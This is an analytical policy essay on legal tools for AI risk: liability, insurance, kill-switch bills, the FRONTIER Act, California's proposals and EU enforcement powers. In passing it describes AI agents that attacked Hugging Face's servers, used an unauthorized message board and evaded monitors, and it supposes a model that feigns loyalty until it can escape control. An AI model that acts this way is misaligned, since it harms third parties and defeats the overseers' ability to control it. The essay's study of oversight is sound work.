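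Now suppose better disclosure makes the developer's fault easier to prove and raises the chance of liability to 90 percent. The table compares this developer with one that could pay for all the harm.

| Chance of being held liable | Value to a company that can pay $20 billion | Value to a company that can pay $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million | $500 million |
| 90% | $180 million | $900 million |
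| 100% | $200 million | $1 billion |

Disclosure raises the precaution's value to the poorer company by only $80 million, and even with perfect proof the company would gain a fifth of what society gains from the precaution. Disclosure therefore fixes problems of proof but not a company's inability to pay damages.

Better disclosure strengthens deterrence much more when the harm is smaller. If the accident would cost $1 billion, either company could pay the damages in full. The precaution would be worth $10 million to society, and better disclosure would raise its value to the company from $5 million to $9 million. Most of the harm that AI agents and chatbots have done so far is small enough for the companies to pay for in full.

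Shavell's model leaves out some reasons for care, such as a developer's fear of losing customers and its staff's desire not to cause a disaster. But the model also assumes at first that the company knows how likely an accident is. When Shavell dropped that assumption, he found that a company that underestimates the danger takes even less care. AI developers could underestimate it, since they concede that they do not fully understand their AI models.

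Shavell concluded in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) that using liability and regulation together is generally best. The regulator sets a minimum standard for everyone, and the threat of damages pushes the more dangerous companies to do more than the minimum. If companies can pay very little or would rarely face a lawsuit, the threat adds nothing and safety depends on regulation alone. SB 53 sets no such minimum standard.

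### Companies that cannot pay

Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of minors and struggling to earn revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Bankruptcy generally halts lawsuits against a company, and injured people are usually paid only after secured lenders, so victims can go without full compensation even when the harm falls short of a catastrophe.

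The largest developers are much richer. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts Anthropic's expected value at more than $1 trillion, which makes the $20 billion in the example look low. The company could not pay victims with that value directly. It could raise money by selling new shares, but after a disaster involving its own models, investors might pay very little for them, which would reduce its ability to pay just when the claims arrived.

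Insurance could fill only part of the gap. Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the company might be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms or at all. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares this with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers excluded hacking from ordinary policies before a specialized market developed. Insurers are already writing AI exclusions and selling some AI policies. The comparison is encouraging for moderate losses but less so for a catastrophe, because insurers need many separate risks to spread their losses, and a widely used model could fail everywhere at once.

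### Strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants liability to be the main way of governing AI. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that current US law is too weak because it requires plaintiffs to prove negligence and tightly limits punitive damages.

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm from its system even if it had taken reasonable care. Victims would no longer need internal messages to show which precautions the developer had neglected, though they would still have to prove causation. Strict liability could also make a company think harder about whether to build a dangerous system, since careful testing would not excuse it from paying. But in the worked example, strict liability could not deter the company more than perfect proof would, because the company would have no more money to pay damages.

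Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until the government regulates frontier AI properly. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers profit from their systems while other people bear much of the risk. Shavell's conditions support Weil's view for ordinary harm, but they favor regulation for catastrophes.

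Weil (2024) argues in *The limits of liability* that liability cannot address every risk from AI. Liability gives companies little reason to fund safety research that also benefits their rivals. Courts are unlikely to award damages for diffuse harms such as misinformation in an election. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and strict rules in one country may send developers to another.

### Punitive damages for near misses

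A developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe after it happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for that risk beforehand, through punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could have been a very large one. The victim would receive ordinary compensation plus a sum that reflects the larger risk the developer took.

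Suppose that careless testing creates a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the same carelessness has a 10 percent chance of causing a smaller accident that a court can handle, an award of $10 billion for that accident would make the developer's expected liability equal to the expected harm from the disaster. If the chance of the smaller accident were only 1 percent, the award would have to be $100 billion, which the company in the earlier example could not pay. The method works only if these smaller accidents are much more common than disasters.

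Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* raises the possibility of an AI system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a system would give courts no earlier failure to punish. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did give a warning, which makes that attack a good candidate for Weil's approach of punishing smaller failures that warn of a catastrophe. But a court would have to estimate how likely similar failures were to cause a catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about that.

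Existing law would also limit punitive damages. California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, all of which go far beyond carelessness. The US Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If Hugging Face had lost $10 million, that guideline would suggest a maximum of about $90 million, not $10 billion. The limit is not absolute, because courts can give some weight to harm that nearly happened, but no statute could remove it.

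A developer might respond by preventing the small accidents without making a disaster any less likely. For example, it could train its agents to leave outside websites alone but neglect their tendency to deceive their monitors. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes basing damages largely on how closely the small harm is connected to the large one, so that companies gain most from fixing faults that could cause both.

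A developer facing an award of billions of dollars would also have a strong reason to hide its near misses. Weil's proposal therefore needs compulsory reporting of near misses, with penalties for failing to report, which SB 53 mostly lacks.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear example

Weil would also require developers to buy insurance. In his framework, as Harvard College (2026) described it when announcing a talk, the required amount would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. If the company in the worked example bought $80 billion of cover on top of its own $20 billion, victims could recover their full losses.

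Whether the insurance made the company more careful would depend on the premiums. If the insurer understood the precaution and lowered the premium to reflect it, the precaution would be worth $500 million to the company at a 50 percent chance of liability, five times as much as before. If the insurer could not tell careful developers from careless ones, the company would get no discount for the precaution. Insurers would therefore need access to test results and incident logs, and might become useful inspectors. But no law can make them insure a risk they consider too large.

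The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Companies would not build reactors without protection from unlimited claims, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Under its current rules, the operator of a large reactor buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Their liability ends there, and Congress has promised to decide how to compensate any remaining victims. After a serious release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

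An AI version of the nuclear industry's shared liability pool would help victims get paid sooner and give developers a reason to watch one another, because each would pay for the others' accidents. But the nuclear industry spreads the cost over more than 90 reactors. Five to eight large AI developers would each have to contribute $2 billion to $3.2 billion to reach $16 billion, and that total is still less than the company in the worked example could pay alone.

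The main objection is to the cap. It works like a low level of assets in Shavell's formula, since a company does not pay for harm above it. Taxpayers or victims bear the rest, so the cap in effect subsidizes a dangerous business. The nuclear scheme is tolerable because it relies on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, rather than on damages, to keep reactors safe. The commission licenses and inspects reactors, and can shut them down. Without an equivalent regulator for AI, Congress would limit developers' liability and get little safety in return.

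The nuclear pool is also largely untested. Claims after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island cost about $71 million, and the operators have never had to use the shared layer.

### Bills on developers' liability

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on the same day as Hawley's bill for testing by the Energy Department. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and so settle the dispute over whether a chatbot is a service. Injured people, classes of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all sue in federal court. The official summary by Durbin and Hawley, in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes several other changes:

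- Developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products.
- They could not use contracts to waive customers' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability.
- Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered the harm and its cause, or should have.
- States could keep or pass stronger protections.

The bill would require plaintiffs claiming a defective design to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible, according to National Law Review. That could be harder than meeting California's existing standard, and would often require the developer's internal research. But the bill would also let plaintiffs use circumstantial evidence of a defect, so a pattern of similar injuries might partly make up for missing logs.

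The bill also partly addresses insolvency. If the developer could not pay, the victim could recover from the "deployer", the business that used the system. A hospital using a bankrupt company's chatbot could owe what the company would have owed. This would give business customers a reason to avoid financially weak or careless developers, but it would not provide enough money to cover a catastrophe.

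The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes supporters including the trial lawyers' association and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which helped to bring the Habib case. These groups have experience of the obstacles victims face, but their members would also earn fees from the new lawsuits. PolicySoup's bill tracker page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists the bill as still in committee. State Senator Rachel Ventura introduced a similar bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026).

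Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed to limit liability instead. Her RISE Act of June 2025 would protect developers from some lawsuits over harm that occurs when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about their models, and they would lose the protection if they acted recklessly. Professionals would have better information about their tools. But the chance of liability in the formula would fall to zero in the cases the act covers, and the published information would have to make users careful enough to make up for the lost deterrence.

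### Harm that money cannot repair

Damages are supposed to return victims, as nearly as money can, to their position before the harm. Courts accept a poor approximation when someone dies, because the family is still there to receive the money. After a catastrophe that killed most people, there might be no plaintiffs, no solvent defendant and no court. Damages also cannot undo some lesser harms, such as the spread of an engineered virus or the release of a dangerous model that thousands of people have copied.

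The prospect of such a catastrophe also adds little to the legal incentive. For the company in the worked example, damages of $20 billion and the end of humanity would have the same financial effect. Any legal pressure to prevent the worst outcomes therefore has to come before they happen, through rules, charges for near misses or orders to stop.

Four nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, four days before California sued OpenAI. They want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and from letting AI conduct or direct research into such systems on its own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

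Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same statute as California's suit. That statute does not let private plaintiffs collect damages. The plaintiffs cite incidents including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. They also quote the companies' leaders, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

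The groups first have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the groups argue that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, so this requirement may not defeat their suit.

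Proving the case will be harder, because the incidents so far did limited damage and an executive's forecast does not prove that the company is breaking the law today. A judge might reasonably order one company to fix a faulty test environment, but would hesitate to halt five developers' research based on a disputed prediction. The judge would also need a workable definition of "more capable". An order would not bind developers outside the case, including the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models.

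## Orders to stop, fines and the contest over who holds these powers

The nonprofits suing five AI developers are asking a judge for the kind of order that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can issue to a reactor operator without going to court. No US agency has a comparable power over frontier models. A regulator that learns of a danger might want to demand the company's records, make the company correct a fault, restrict the model or shut it down. The table shows who can take each of these steps in the United States now, and who could under current proposals.

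| Step | Who can do it now | Who would gain the power |
|---|---|---|
| Demand records | State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, in an investigation | The Energy Department under S. 2938; Homeland Security and Commerce under two House bills |
| Order a correction | A judge, in a lawsuit | Homeland Security after an incident; Commerce or California in an emergency |
| Restrict a model | A judge; the Commerce Department, through export controls | The same three |
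| Shut a model down | A judge, in a lawsuit | The same three |

Congress had not agreed on a federal framework by July 2026, so AI was subject to state laws and general statutes, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). An attorney general with strong evidence can ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, sometimes within a day. But most of the evidence is in the company's files, and California was still complaining about OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas when it sued.

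### The order that took two Claude models offline

The Commerce Department has already used a law written for other purposes to stop two frontier models. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline the same day, Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports. American customers also lost access, although the letter concerned only foreigners.

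The most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). That law lets the department tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about selling chips to China, but none had been as broad as this one.

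The government did not publish or explain the letter. Anthropic said officials were worried about ways to get around the models' safeguards. It described the weaknesses as minor and common to other companies' models. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

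Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had added safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Outsiders cannot tell whether the danger was serious, but if it was, the order worked much better than a lawsuit would have. Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon led some observers to suspect that the administration was targeting the company.

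### Four proposals for stopping a model

Two House bills, a draft bill from Anthropic and a set of California recommendations would each create a power designed for AI.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | How the company can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A determination that a serious incident has occurred | No waiting period | Petition the Secretary within 48 hours, which does not suspend the order; go to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
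| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, then a written finding | As soon as the company receives the order | Ask for a hearing within 10 days; go to court after a final order |
| Anthropic's draft | A court | The government's proof of imminent catastrophic risk | After the court rules | Contest the case before any block takes effect |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control | Immediately | Go to court and ask a judge to suspend the order |

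### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argues that no law guarantees developers can shut down their own most powerful systems.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users and suspend risky accounts. It covers models that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at cloud prices. The company must also offer the model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could give an order after any of these incidents:

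- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a model escapes control by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires anyone to suffer harm, so the bill covers near misses that California's reporting law leaves out. But the incident must already have happened. If a test showed that a model was likely to attack a power grid, the Secretary would have to wait for the attack or for some other listed incident.

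An order would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which could serve as evidence for people who later sued. The department would have to verify by audit or inspection that the company had obeyed.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. Fines for other violations could reach $2 million a day. The Secretary would have five days to answer a company's petition, and a petition left unanswered would count as refused.

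The bill might not have covered the attack that drew attention to it. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* points out that the bill excludes incidents during red-teaming (simulated attacks meant to expose a system's faults) or other structured testing. It is unclear whether this exclusion would apply. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one, but it does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI would surely rely on that phrase. The research prototype would also fall outside the bill because no customer could use it. Congress could close the testing gap by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

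### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day. It would create a complete system of oversight led by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for large developers' safety frameworks, whereas California mostly lets the companies decide what goes in them. Large developers would also need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their frameworks.

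Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they had good reason to believe one had occurred. Unlike in California, stolen weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack if at least one of the models exceeded the 10^26 threshold.

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The review would also cover internal use. The verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first.

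The benefit-and-risk test is a loose safety standard. A developer could justify a considerable chance of disaster by claiming that its model might cure major diseases. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct, so the main penalty for careless work would be losing their licence. The bill itself does not fine a developer for rejecting a verifier's recommended corrections.

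A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The power over internal use would let the government stop a model like OpenAI's prototype.

Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on January 1, 2027. The company could request a hearing until January 11, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of receiving the request, by February 10 at the latest. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The order would lapse by February 15 unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final order, which could last another 90 days, until May 16. Every renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

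No court could review the provisional order before a final order was issued, except on a constitutional claim. The company could therefore lose its model for up to 45 days before a judge considered whether the danger was real. The federal district court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

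The bill would also prevent federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another order like the one against Anthropic would be unenforceable if it rested substantially on that ground. An administration might still claim a different ground, such as foreign espionage, so a court would have to examine its real reasons.

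### A duty of care, or a judge's approval first

The Senate negotiators' plan for a duty of care would let the commerce secretary make developers prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Officials could act earlier than they could with an emergency order, because they would not need to wait for an incident or predict a catastrophe. But developers could dispute what counts as "reasonable" and keep running their models during the dispute, unless the final law set a deadline and let the secretary impose interim restrictions.

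Anthropic's draft, which leaked in October, would require the government to persuade a court before blocking a model. The company was itself subject to an order without a hearing in June, and it would benefit commercially from a rule that made its models hard to stop. Court approval need not be slow, since judges can hear urgent requests within hours. Proof is a harder problem, because an official who suspected that an unreleased model could disable its monitors would need the developer's test results to convince a judge. The safeguard is therefore acceptable only if officials already have a right to those results.

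### California's recommendations

Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety rules in September 2026. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting recommendations came out in November, two days after the state sued OpenAI. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says they would let the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. They would also let it limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

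Developers would have to show that they could shut down their models. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what went wrong and update its safety guidance.

Several other recommendations address weaknesses in SB 53. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, down from 15 days, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the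 laboratories to keep the work.

None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, wanted Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

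### What the European Commission can already do

The European Union has given the European Commission most of the powers that US officials lack. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on developers of general-purpose models. It can take these steps:

1. It can request documents and information from the developer.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access to the model, including its source code.
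3. It can tell the developer to comply with the act or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has identified. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, gives misleading information or ignores the earlier steps.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in turnover could owe $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The Commission must hear the developer before fining it. The developer can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. An appeal does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, but the judges can suspend it if the case is urgent.

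The process is designed for careful investigation and has no fixed timetable for an emergency. The Commission may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requiring anything, and can make the developer's promises in that dialogue binding. The dialogue could produce a good correction, but it could also take months.

The AI Act mostly covers models on the European market, so the Commission would struggle to use these powers on a research prototype that stayed inside a laboratory in San Francisco. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but not these powers over model developers. OpenAI's use of the German wiki, on which the Commission has an incident report, could become an early test of these powers.

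### What federal law would displace

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, independent auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three states' frontier safety laws as targets of this preemption. A state could argue that obligations already in force are not "new", but the sponsors plainly intended to replace them.

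The FRONTIER Act would displace state laws with no end date, whereas the June draft it grew from would have done so for only three years. The bill could also leave a gap, because it gives developers a year to publish their federal safety frameworks but sets no such delay for preemption. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, AVERI asked for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, which seems an easy change to make.

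States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so California's claims against OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance would probably survive. The bill's three areas also do not include emergency shutdowns, so California might keep a power to stop models but lose the incident reports and audits it would need to decide when to use that power. OpenAI or another developer could still argue that a state order conflicted with a federal one.

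Industry groups want one national rule. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that states could define AI products differently and that the cost would hurt small businesses most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Of that, $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

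These arguments are weak against the three states' frontier safety laws, which share a template and place their main duties on large companies. The better argument for a national rule is that a catastrophe would cross state lines, and a federal agency could use classified information that California's government does not have.

Supporters of state enforcement reply that Congress has done very little. In a statement reported by Roll Call (2026), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a "federal ceiling". Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but thinks states should keep authority over matters such as fraud and children's safety. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the draft's proposed limit on state laws. States can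 also act if federal officials are unwilling to, as California's lawsuit shows.

The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states without a new law. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports.

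Pressure on states to drop or weaken AI laws may work even if the legal theory behind it fails in court. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that Fiefia's frontier safety bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

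### After the November elections

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only weaker state laws. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte, her Republican partner, has not yet agreed to the changes.

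A federal minimum would let California adopt its stricter proposals, but someone would have to decide which state laws are stricter. A state law that required reports within 48 hours, but only of incidents that injured someone, would be stricter than the federal one on speed and weaker on coverage. Congress could avoid years of litigation by comparing individual provisions instead of whole laws.

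President Trump could veto the resulting bill. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in several proposals but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. Like S. 2938, the House bills will expire in January if Congress has not passed them. California, where the incoming governor supports legislation, could enact a shutdown law before Congress does.

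### Abuse, error and delay

Officials would be tempted to use a power to stop a company's main product for political ends. Both federal bills would give that power to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to consult the expert under secretary but could ignore the advice. A final order would require a technical assessment only if the department had already published relevant methods, so a secretary could avoid that check by publishing none. State officials have political ambitions too, and CalMatters notes that Newsom is widely expected to run for president.

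A mistaken order would do harm even if officials issued it in good faith. Developers replace their models every few months, so a 45-day order could last for much of the time a model is its developer's newest product. It would also harm hospitals or businesses that depended on the model.

The opposite objection is that fines and damages come too late to undo a catastrophe. An emergency order could also come too late, because it can't retrieve a model's weights after people have downloaded them. Officials would have to act before the release.

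When a catastrophe is possible, acting too late is worse than acting wrongly, because officials can lift a mistaken order. That justifies letting an order take effect at once, but not preventing judges from reviewing it for 45 days. California's proposal is better because the model stops immediately and the company can ask a judge the same day to let it restart. The state should also have to publish its reasons, with redactions for security, so that the public can tell a real emergency from a political one.

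Even a well-designed emergency power would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. If the 72-hour rule had applied and OpenAI's staff had understood the alert of June 27, officials could have had a report by June 30, nine days before the attack began. But agents using an unauthorized message board would hardly have justified a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The useful order at that point would have been to keep the tests stopped until the agents were isolated and the monitors were on. A power to order such corrections would be less open to abuse than a shutdown power, because the company could continue its other work and would lose only a few days of testing to a mistaken order.
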